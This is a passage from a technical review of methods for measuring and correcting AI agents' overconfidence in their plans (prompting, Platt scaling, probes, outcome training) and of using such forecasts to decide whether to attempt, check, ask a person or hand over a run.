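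Those gains are similar in size to EPC-AW's, but part of them may come from a stronger model assisting a weaker one. Opus 4.6 gained only about 2.5 points on each benchmark when it wrote reminders for itself. This is the closer comparison because EPC-AW also uses one model to advise itself, although the tasks and models were very different. Wu and colleagues also found that occasional reminders worked better than constant ones, whereas CESR's warnings stay in the planner's memory for the rest of the run.

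Lessons can also be wrong. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes how agents that use Reflexion can store a false diagnosis of a failure and keep acting on it in later attempts. An agent that wrongly concludes that an approach never works may not try it again. The accuracy results suggest that CESR's warnings help more than they harm on average, but Wang and colleagues published only two of the warnings, so their general quality is unknown.

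Reminders seem the most likely explanation of the three. This explanation fits the large gain from adding CESR, the lack of gain from IPS alone, and the good results with a plain average. It can't account for why IPS did so much better than averaging on HotpotQA, unless IPS triggered more or better warnings.

### Whether calibration improved

Wang and colleagues offer a fourth explanation, that EPC-AW makes the planner better calibrated. They argue that Retry and Rollback do worse because both rely on diagnoses from miscalibrated agents. But EPC-AW's diagnoser is a copy of the same model, so EPC-AW also relies on a miscalibrated agent.

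The content of the two published warnings supports their explanation. Both tell the planner not to assume it can get certain information, which is advice about feasibility. A planner that followed this advice might well become more realistic.

The gain in accuracy might also come from better plans rather than better calibration. For example, if the planner gives every plan a 90% chance of working, a warning might lead it to search for named whistleblowers instead of a complete list. Accuracy would rise, but the planner might still give its next infeasible plan a 90% chance. The paper reports no predicted probabilities, ECE or Brier score, so better calibration is only an inference from accuracy, and the results can't show whether the planner has become better at judging its plans.

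Even the 1-to-5 ratings could have provided a first check. If calibration improved, the diagnoser's verdicts should show highly rated plans meeting their goals more often after the warnings than before. The verdicts aren't fully reliable, but a person could check a sample of them.

### An experiment that would decide

A better test would run these six versions on the same questions, with the same model, tools and total token budget:

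| Version | Plan carried out | Warnings the planner reads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | Its own, with the budget spent however it likes | None |
| Candidates only | Planner's favorite of nine | None |
| Selection only | IPS choice | None |
| Warnings only | Planner's favorite of nine | Its own |
| EPC-AW | IPS choice | Its own |
| Borrowed warnings | Planner's favorite of nine | Written for other questions |

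The warnings-only version should still calculate the IPS choice and write a warning whenever it differs from the planner's top choice, but carry out the planner's choice anyway. If this version matched EPC-AW, plan selection would be useful only for triggering warnings. If it did no better than the candidates-only version, Wang and colleagues would be right that each part depends on the other.

The borrowed warnings test whether the advice has to fit the question. "Don't assume that the information exists" is good advice for many searches. If borrowed warnings worked as well as the system's own, a fixed sentence in the planner's instructions might too, without the six extra calls per round. Saving the search results would also help, because two versions that sent the same query would then get the same pages.

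Measuring calibration requires a separate step, because the versions will make different plans. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which copies of a model receive the same evidence and differ only in one item of memory. To apply it here, the researchers would save the system's state just before a warning enters the memory. They would ask the planner how likely each of the nine plans is to reach its goal if carried out correctly, then add the warning and ask again about the same plans. They would then carry out the plans from the saved state, and people who know the facts would judge which ones could have worked.

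Suppose half the plans could work and the planner first gives every plan an 80% chance of success. If the warning lowers every estimate to 50%, the overconfidence disappears, but the estimates still don't separate good plans from bad ones. If the warning lowers only the estimates for the hopeless plans, to 20%, the estimates now help show which plans are feasible. If the estimates don't change but accuracy still rises in the main experiment, the warning improves the plans without improving calibration.

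The researchers should also ask the agent to estimate its probability of answering the whole question correctly, before the first round and after each later one. They should score these estimates separately for each round, since Lin and colleagues found that pooling them can hide overconfidence late in a run.

The test also needs enough questions. If two versions get different results on a fifth of the questions, a single run on 100 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 4-point difference, roughly the lead of IPS over the plain average, would take nearly 1,000 questions. The six benchmarks contain 1,052, so running every version on all of them would be just enough.

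## How to correct a prediction by prompting, rescaling or training

EPC-AW changes how an agent plans, and its experiments never measured a probability. Other researchers have tried to correct the agent's stated chance of success without changing its plans. Their methods range in effort from changing one prompt to retraining the model on thousands of attempts.

Nearly all of this work corrects forecasts of success on the whole task. The same methods can also correct just the planner's confidence in its plans, but this requires different outcome data, such as an auditor's verdicts on whether each saved plan could have worked.

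### Ask for faults first

Kaddour and colleagues gave reviewers of finished patches one of two prompts. With the ordinary prompt, they asked the reviewer how likely the patch was to be correct. With the other, they told the reviewer that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and to estimate the probability only after looking for them.

One task was to make the search system of OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, return a missing identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw that the one-line patch matched how the code handled similar identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer read further and noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

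The fault-finding prompt reduced the error for all three models:

| Model | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, fault-finding review | Overconfidence, ordinary | Overconfidence, fault-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 39 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 55 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 34 points | 20 points |

The errors are still large. Reviewers looking for faults gave 45% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, compared with 72% of them under the ordinary prompt. The longer review also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

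The average may have fallen because the reviewer lowered its estimates for every patch, which improves calibration whenever most patches fail. Or the reviewer may have found real faults and lowered its estimates mainly for the bad patches. To distinguish the two, Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop separately for patches that worked and patches that failed.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, fault-finding |
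|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so looking for faults didn't help it tell them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for the bad patches, as one would expect if they had found real faults. But with only 100 tasks, chance could explain the difference for either model (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

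All of this happened after the work was done, and only part of it would carry over to plans. The OpenLibrary reviewer could trace the code to the function that left out the identifier. Someone reviewing the plan to search for a complete list of Theranos whistleblowers has only the plan and what the agent has gathered so far, and can't confirm from these that the list doesn't exist. That reviewer can still ask what must be true for the plan to work and what evidence supports it. One of the main assumptions would be that a complete list exists, and the reviewer would find no evidence for it. Models can sometimes find such weak points in advance, as the forecaster in the qutebrowser task did when it identified the name of an internal setting as a possible problem.

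Telling a model only to be careful is probably less useful. Barkan and colleagues told models to consider "very carefully" whether they could solve a problem, without telling them what to look for, and every model was still overconfident.

Asking for reasons to doubt a forecast may not help either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts on forecasting questions. One prompt combined hypothetical scenarios with a premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that things have gone wrong and explains why. It improved the average error score by only 0.004, well within chance, and no prompt in that test differed reliably from the control after correction for the number of comparisons. The questions weren't about a model's own plans, so the result is a reason to doubt that such prompts would help there, but it doesn't rule it out.

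A builder could run the same test on plans. The planner would estimate its chance of success, list the plan's assumptions and the support for each, and then estimate again. If the estimates fall further for plans that an auditor later finds unworkable than for other plans, the exercise adds information. If they fall equally for all plans, the builder can get the same benefit without extra model calls by lowering every estimate by the same amount afterward.

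Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the forecast made before the work with the ordinary review of the patch. Using the lower of the two estimates reduced the ECE to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude. Using the higher one gave both models their best AUROC (0.68 and 0.65) but also their worst ECE. The differences in ranking may be noise, but if the forecasts will be rescaled anyway, the version that ranks tasks best is the better choice, even if its estimates are too high, because rescaling can easily correct that.

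### Rescale with past outcomes

The plumber who promised every customer a 90% chance could have improved her forecasts by checking her records. Platt scaling does this for forecasts that vary. It takes past forecasts and their outcomes, and fits a curve that turns each stated probability *p* into a corrected one:

corrected forecast = σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*)

The logit of *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the result back into a probability. *a* controls how far apart the corrected forecasts are, and *b* moves them all up or down. Logistic regression finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the record.

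The agent from the ten-task example solved three of the five tasks it rated at 90% and one of the five it rated at 70%. The best fit is *a* = 1.33 and *b* = −2.51, which turns 90% into 60% and 70% into 20%, the agent's actual success rates. It also corrects forecasts the agent hasn't made before, so a future 80% becomes about 34%. Ten tasks are far too few for a real correction.

When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model was prompted to look for faults. The 0.01 probably overstates the improvement, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks by chance. This suggests that the correction was fitted and scored on the same tasks. Even so, rescaling clearly improved GPT's calibration more than the new prompt did, and it took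 almost no extra computation.

Platt scaling can't improve the ranking of the forecasts. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that a curve that always rises, as Platt's does when *a* is positive, leaves the order of the forecasts and therefore the AUROC unchanged. GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. Because that ranking is so weak, most of GPT's corrected forecasts should end up fairly near its 35% success rate, so they do little to show which patches to check.

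For the same reason, rescaling doesn't change which plan an agent prefers. If a planner rates a hopeless search at 90% and a workable one at 70%, applying the same increasing function to both still leaves the hopeless search rated higher. The correction matters only when someone compares the prediction with something else, such as the resources an attempt would take or another agent's forecast.

A simpler method, temperature scaling, leaves out *b* and divides the logit by a constant. It works badly for agents that usually fail, because it can pull a forecast toward 50% but never past it. If every forecast is above 50% and the agent succeeds 22% of the time, the average error must be at least 28 points. Shen tested 11 small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and 8 of the 22 combinations had this problem. For the smallest Qwen model on one set, temperature scaling left an ECE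 of 0.28, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.06. Many of the agents in the earlier tables solved fewer than half their tasks, so their builders need the *b* term.

The correction relies on future tasks resembling past ones, and sometimes they are similar enough. In *Blind Spots*, subtracting each model's overconfidence on the easier command-line tasks from its forecasts on the harder ones would have left an average error of only 2 or 3 points.

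The correction stops working when the success rate changes but the forecasts don't, which can happen when someone changes the harness without telling the model. It can also fail when applied to a new model. For example, a correction fitted to GPT-5.2-Codex's 35% success rate would make forecasts much too low for today's frontier models on the cleaned-up SWE-bench Pro tasks, nearly all of which they solve.

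Shen's results show that a correction may have to be fitted separately for each model on each set of questions. Across the 14 combinations of model and question set that temperature scaling could handle, a single temperature left an average ECE of 0.157. Using one temperature per question set barely reduced it, to 0.155, but fitting one for each combination reduced it to 0.072.

Weak ranking also limits how much any correction can help on a new task. Shen chose confidence cut-offs on science questions so that no more than 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong, then used them on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. About half of Llama3.1-8B's accepted answers were wrong, and rescaling its confidence separately for each question set made no difference.

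### Look at signals the agent doesn't state

If an agent's stated forecasts rank tasks poorly, a better ranking requires another source of information. One candidate is the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote.

Fixed rules for combining these probabilities are unreliable. In one customer-service test by Bouchard and Chauhan, a score based on token probabilities predicted Qwen3.5-9B's successes with an AUROC of 0.73 when they averaged it over the turns. Combining the same scores differently gave an AUROC of 0.23, which means failures usually scored higher than successes.

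In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) learn the rule from past runs instead. Their method reduces each run to 48 numbers, which describe how token probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, what they look like in the first and last steps, and how long the run is. A logistic model weights these numbers and converts their sum into a probability of success. The model has so few parameters that a few hundred labelled runs are enough to train it. In a comparison using 100 to 400 runs, it was more accurate and more stable than larger neural networks.

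The version that keeps only the most useful numbers did better than the agent's stated confidence on all three of the datasets that the paper features:

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, learned | AUROC, stated | AUROC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

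Most of the large improvement on Humanity's Last Exam probably comes from learning that the agent usually fails, since the AUROC barely rose. The learned forecasts had a Brier score of 0.09. An agent that answers 10% of the questions correctly could get the same score by always forecasting a 10% chance of success.

Like Platt scaling, the method can fail on new kinds of task. A model trained on SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.30 instead of 0.10. Training on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and testing on Humanity's Last Exam gave an ECE of 0.50. Training on a broader mix of data helped. On the web and tool tasks of GAIA, the method had an ECE of 0.12 after training on all seven other datasets, compared with 0.14 after training on GAIA itself, although its ranking was somewhat worse (AUROC 0.65 against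 0.69).

This form of the method can't warn anyone before the agent acts, because it uses the whole run. Its strongest single signal usually came from the first or last step, and for GPQA the last step mattered most.

Zhang and colleagues' AUROC figures compare runs on different questions, so they may partly reflect which questions are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) removed this effect by testing other predictors on repeated attempts at the same task. Their AUROC for three Llama models was 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty, but it stayed at about 0.50 for the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B. Across 17 models in another dataset, stronger models' failures were harder to predict, though the models also differed in other ways.

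Other researchers examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. They use a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in these numbers. Probes require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an online service usually don't provide.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate answers in chains of arithmetic, for example by adding one to a correct result or multiplying it by ten, and had small models continue from them. The researchers' probes distinguished altered chains from unaltered ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. The models rarely expressed doubt in their text. When they were required to give a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and error rates were similar at both.

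Reading the probe instead of asking the model may not correct the prediction. Among the altered chains, the same probes were no better than guessing at predicting which ones would end in a wrong answer because of the planted error (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). A probe can respond strongly to every altered chain, whether or not the model later recovers. The estimate is rough because the models solved less than a third of even the unaltered problems, which left few correct answers that the planted errors could change.

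The Theranos failure might be even harder for such a probe to detect. Goel and colleagues planted errors that clashed with the rest of the problem, but the Theranos planner introduced the false assumption itself, and its memory may have contained nothing that contradicted it.

Some probes work before the model has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on activations at the end of the instructions to predict whether the model would succeed. This prediction comes early enough to influence whether an agent takes on a task. The signal weakened when the model reasoned at length before answering, as most agents now do.

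Probes applied early in a run may also be detecting the difficulty of the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two models that had attempted each of 500 software repairs ten times. When the probes compared attempts at the same task, their average AUROC over the first ten turns was about 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. But they could identify the codebase the agent was working on almost perfectly. An estimate of difficulty would still be useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, though a record of past success on similar tasks might work as well.

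### Train on what happened

Training changes the forecasts themselves and can use any feature of a task that the model detects. Hathidara had a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and state at every step its chance of completing the task. Each training round used six attempts at each of four tasks, which comes to 2,880 attempts over 120 rounds.

Hathidara scored the forecast at each step against the final outcome of the attempt. The reward for a forecast *p* was

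reward = 1 − (*p* − outcome)²

This is the Brier score turned upside down, so that higher is better. If the true chance of success is *q*, the agent earns on average

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and reduces the expected reward otherwise. If the true chance is 20%, the average reward is 0.48 for a forecast of 80%, 0.80 for a forecast of 0%, and 0.84 for the accurate forecast of 20%.

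Some sensible-looking rewards lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the honest 20% would earn 0.68 and a forecast of 0% would earn 0.80, so training would push the agent toward extremes. On recorded runs from a simulated shop, Hathidara found that this reward produced about as good a ranking as the Brier reward. This is consistent with a push toward extremes, because exaggerated forecasts can still be in the right order.

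In the live ALFWorld experiments, the agent also received a reward for solving the task and a small bonus to stop its forecasts from collapsing to 0% or 100%. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward.

| Measure | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Mean forecast, all steps | 47.5% | 8.2% to 16.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
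| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |

A control version that rewarded the agent for stating its forecast in the right format, but not for accuracy, left the ECE at 0.43. The improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward for accurate forecasts, which did not make the agent noticeably worse at the tasks.

Much of the improvement came from learning a low base rate. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always forecast 6% would have had an ECE near zero and matched the trained agents' Brier scores over all steps. In the first three steps, where about 20% of forecasts came from successful attempts, the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157. Always forecasting 20% there would have scored about 0.15 to 0.16, so most of the trained agents probably did slightly better.

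The bonus seems to explain why two of the versions were less well calibrated than the others. In one of them, the bonus for a forecast *p* was 0.1 × 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. When this is added to the Brier reward, the forecast with the highest expected reward moves from the true chance of success, *q*, to (*q* + 0.2) / 1.4. For a step with a 6% chance of success, that forecast is about 18%. The mean forecast in that version was 16%, and its ECE was 0.115. Two other versions had a bonus for forecasts that differed from the average for the task, and they had mean forecasts of about 8% and ECEs of about 0.05. Anyone repeating this training should check that any added bonus doesn't reward the agent for misstating its chances.

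The AUROC in the first three steps shows that the agent learned something beyond the base rate. It mainly learned which tasks it would fail. Before training, the agent's most likely opening forecast was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks that Hathidara checked. After training, the AUROC of the opening forecasts, which the agent makes before seeing the result of any action, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Comparisons between attempts at the same task showed no clear improvement, so the agent hadn't learned to notice when a particular attempt was going wrong.

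Even between tasks, training mostly helped the agent tell easy tasks from hard ones sooner. The untrained agent could already do so after a step or two. When Hathidara selected the half of the tasks with the highest average forecasts over the first three steps, the success rate was about 35% to 36% with or without training. The training would be most useful to someone who has to decide at the start.

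The results outside this setting are mixed. In TextWorld, a collection of text games, the trained agent got better at telling its own attempts apart in the first three steps, but Hathidara couldn't establish that the forecast reward was the cause. In the simulated shop, the live agent succeeded too rarely to test this. A model twice the size improved slightly on ALFWorld, but the improvement could be due to chance. Each live ALFWorld version came from a single training run, and both models are very weak by current standards.

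Training can also make other signals less reliable. In recorded TextWorld runs, the certainty of the model's token probabilities predicted success with an AUROC of 0.67 before training and 0.40 afterward. A builder who relies on token probabilities would have to refit that method after retraining the model.

The table compares the methods in rough order of cost.

| Method | Data needed | Effect on calibration | Effect on discrimination | Usable before acting? |
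|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for faults | None | ECE fell by 0.12 to 0.13 but stayed at 0.24 or higher | None for GPT-5.2-Codex, possible gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | Possibly, but these tests used finished patches |
| Platt scaling | One or two hundred past forecasts with outcomes, from the same model and kind of task | Large improvement while tasks stay similar | None | Yes, if the original forecast came before acting |
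| Trajectory features | A few hundred labelled runs with token probabilities | ECE of 0.03 to 0.10 on familiar tasks, up to 0.50 on unfamiliar ones | AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.11 | No, needs the finished run |
| Activation probes | Labelled examples and access to the model's internals | Not the focus of these tests | Near-perfect at finding planted errors, about chance at predicting whether they spoil the answer | Yes, for probes that read only the instructions |
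| Training on outcomes | About 2,900 attempts and the ability to retrain the model | ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 | Better early ranking of tasks, no clear gain between attempts at one ALFWorld task | Yes, from the first step |

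## How to decide with a prediction: attempt, check, ask or stop

A 60% chance of success may justify attempting one task but not another, because the decision also depends on the benefit of success and the harm from failure. EPC-AW always carries out its top-ranked plan, so its plan choice doesn't involve this decision.

### When an attempt is worth it

Suppose success brings a gain *G*, failure brings a loss *L*, and declining the task brings nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth on average

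*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80%. If the loss is a quarter of the gain, the threshold is 20%, and the agent should attempt many tasks that it will probably fail. The cost of running the agent reduces *G* and adds to *L*.

Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success on every task but solves only 40% of them. If *G* and *L* both equal 1, it attempts every task and loses 0.2 per task on average. If it could identify the tasks it can solve and attempt only those, it would gain 0.4 per task offered.

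The same overconfidence does harm only when the threshold falls between the true success rate of 40% and the forecast of 80%, which happens when a failure loses between two thirds of *G* and four times *G*. Near the top of that range, the agent loses almost 2 per task by attempting everything. If a failure loses only 0.25, the threshold is 20%, so the agent is right to attempt everything and gains 0.25 per task.

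### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues used their coding contracts to test how models make this choice. They took 271 Python tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each trial offered nine contracts one at a time, and the 512 trials covered every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

For each contract, the model gave its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, was told whether the code passed, and gained or lost a dollar. Earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in its context. Half the tasks were solvable, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

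GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much choosier, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose although its AUROC didn't improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience while getting only slightly better at ranking tasks. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

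A model can earn more without ranking tasks any better because the expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts everything earns zero, however well its forecasts rank the tasks. If it raises its cut-off until it accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per contract from the same forecasts.

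The models' acceptance rates fell further than their forecasts because the models were averse to risk. A model that accepts a contract only when its forecast is above a 75% chance of success weights a lost dollar three times as heavily as a gained one. If many of its forecasts are just above that cut-off, a small drop in confidence makes it decline many more contracts.

The consistent cut-offs in the models' decisions are the best evidence that they chose rationally given their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues also calculated how much each model valued each level of profit, and found that every model preferred more money to less. This finding adds little evidence, because their formula gives the same result for any cut-off strictly between 0% and 100%. The models wrote the forecast and the decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy for the two to agree.

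The instructions may also have caused part of the learning. The model was told that it should decline contracts when it wasn't confident and that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. So the experiment can't show that failures alone would have made Sonnet 3.5 more careful.

### Check a doubtful assumption first

An agent can often find out more before it commits. Suppose a plan works only if one assumption is true, the assumption holds with probability *q*, and a reliable check reduces the payoff by *c*. Checking first, and going ahead only if the assumption holds, has an expected value of *qG* − *c*. This is better than declining when *c* is less than *qG*, and better than going ahead without checking when *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*L*.

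Overconfidence can make an agent skip the checks that would have corrected it. With *q* at 40% and *G* and *L* equal to 1, a check is worth up to 0.4, but an agent that believes *q* is 80% would value it at only 0.2. If running the check reduces the agent's gain by 0.3, the agent would skip it, attempt every task and lose 0.2 per task on average. With the check, it would have gained 0.1 per task on average.

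Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, describes a method for deciding which assumptions to check. Active Epistemic Control, or AEC, works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate plans and lists each plan's preconditions, such as "the microwave is open", with the answer the plan needs.
2. The system keeps two separate records, one for facts the agent has observed and one for beliefs it has only guessed.
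3. It picks a precondition that is in neither record. A predictor uses the facts, and never the beliefs, to estimate the probability that the precondition holds and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. If the probability is close to 50% or the uncertainty is high, the agent goes and looks, and the answer becomes a fact. Otherwise the system records the prediction as a belief.
5. In both cases, it drops every plan that needs the opposite answer.
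6. When no preconditions are left to resolve, or the agent has used up its allowance of checks, a verifier examines the best remaining plan using only the facts. The agent carries out the plan only if it passes.

Keeping beliefs out of step 3 prevents one guess from becoming the evidence for the next. A verifier is sound if it never approves an infeasible plan when its facts are correct. Qu proves that with a sound verifier and correct starting facts, the chance that an approved plan is infeasible is at most the sum of the checks' error rates. If five checks are each wrong 1% of the time, the risk is at most 5%.

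The printed algorithm treats a guessed precondition as resolved, but the verifier requires every precondition to be a fact or to follow from the facts, so it would reject a plan that rests on even one correct guess. A builder should have the agent check the chosen plan's remaining guesses before verification. Guesses would then save effort only by ruling out plans, and a wrong guess could still rule out the only good one.

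AEC succeeded on 98.7% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, the best earlier agent in the comparison. The difference is about half a task. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, AEC scored 61.4 on familiar kinds of task and 58.6 on unfamiliar ones. The next best method scored 60.1 and 54.8.

Qu also claims that AEC needs less replanning than other agents, but gives replanning figures only for versions of AEC. Without the verifier, the failure rate on ALFWorld rose from 2% to 9%, and the number of replanning rounds rose from three to six. Learning from failed episodes mattered at least as much as the verifier. AEC solved 88% of the tasks before this learning and about 98% after three or four rounds.

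The verifier is easier to build for a household simulation, where a short list of facts covers most of what can go wrong and the agent can check each one by looking. For AEC to check the assumption that a complete list of whistleblowers exists, the Theranos planner would have had to write it down as a precondition, and even then no single search could have shown that it was false.

### Ask when several actions remain plausible

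When an agent is unsure what the user wants, asking a person can settle it faster than searching. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for deciding when a robot should ask. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next actions, adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and reads off the probability the model gives each one. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn these probabilities into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The robot acts if the set has only one option and otherwise asks a person to choose.

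Suppose the target is 85%. The researchers collect 400 example situations, label the right option in each, and record the probability the model gave it. They find the highest threshold that at least 341 of the 400 probabilities meet. If that threshold is 30%, the set for a new situation contains every option with a probability of at least 30%. The robot asks if the plastic bowl gets 50% and the metal one 35%, and acts if they get 80% and 10%.

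The number 341 is 401 times 0.85, rounded up. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, the probability the model gives its right option is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 401, so it has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or 85%, of reaching the cut-off. This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, but a worse model leads to larger sets and more questions. In practice, Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn.

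The reasoning fails in long tasks if the method treats every step as a separate example. The robot's action at one step changes the situation at the next, so the steps are not independent draws from one distribution. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating each whole task as one example. A task's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to the right action at any step, and the resulting cut-off applies to every step of a new task.

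They tried this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. With a target of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps, while a simpler rule with about the same success rate asked at 72%. But it needed help at least once in 92% of trials, so a person still had to be available nearly all the time.

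The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the examples, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It also holds only on average across tasks. With a target of 85%, the set may leave out the right option in 15% of tasks. If the only option left is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking. A planner that is sure of an infeasible plan could fail in this way.

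Later work has tried to extend the guarantee to longer tasks and to improve the questions agents ask. Lin and colleagues point out that separate guarantees for each step weaken quickly, since a 1% risk at each of 20 steps allows a total risk of up to 20%. They describe newer methods that calibrate all the stages of a system together. Other methods have the agent ask the question whose answer should reveal the most about what the user wants, or train it to ask before an irreversible step.

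A planner can also be given the option to refuse. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026), a model scores each instruction separately for ambiguity, for mentioning things that don't exist and for contradicting the map of the home. The robot should ask a question if it is told "Go to the chair" and there are several chairs, and refuse if it is told "Go to the piano" and there is no piano. With the paper's weights, a score of 0.9 for nonexistence and zeros for the rest give a weighted average of 0.36, which would trigger only a question, so a separate limit on the nonexistence score makes the robot refuse. This check requires a complete map, which an agent searching the web doesn't have.

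Asking more often can make an agent less safe, because people get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measures and models this effect in people who approve a coding agent's actions, and finds that safety is highest when the agent asks about some actions but not all. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52. An agent should therefore ask only when the answer could change what it does.

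### Intervene only if it changes the outcome

Once an agent is running, a monitor can interrupt it when the estimated risk of failure gets too high. Lin and colleagues explain why risk alone is a poor guide. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person might lead to the same estimated risk, but the agent can close the file and can't take back the email. They recommend using the *intervention advantage*, which they take from Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*:

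intervention advantage = expected value with the intervention − expected value of continuing

Suppose two runs each have an 82% risk of failure. Success is worth 1, failure −1, and quitting 0. A stronger model can take over, which subtracts 0.05 from that value. It would rescue run A 90% of the time but run B only 10%.

| Run | Continue | Hand over | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 |
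| B | −0.64 | −0.85 | 0 |

The monitor should hand over run A and quit run B, but a rule that uses only the 82% has to treat them alike.

A high risk of failure doesn't always justify quitting either. If success were worth 10 instead of 1, an agent with an 18% chance of success and no help available should continue, because continuing would be worth 0.98 on average. The chance of success would only need to exceed *L* / (*G* + *L*), or about 9%. Work already done doesn't count, because quitting won't recover it. A cut-off on risk is enough when quitting is the only alternative and the payoffs are the same for every run.

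Zhang and colleagues measured how often this matters by replaying ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and then trying each choice from there. When the estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibrating the agent's confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve decisions, because the cases were still ranked in the same order by confidence.

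They then trained two monitors in the same way, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. The failure monitor fell short of the best choice in hindsight by 0.51 per case, and the handover monitor by 0.09. The expert in these replays knew how to solve the tasks, so the results are an upper limit on what a good handover could achieve.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 could take over from much smaller models. A monitor based on failure risk handed over 48% of the tasks, and the system solved 37%. A monitor trained on the results of handing over handed over 35%, and the system solved 45%. Its average value was still only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately. The gains were also small on mathematics and question-answering tasks, where the only intervention was having the model check its own answer.

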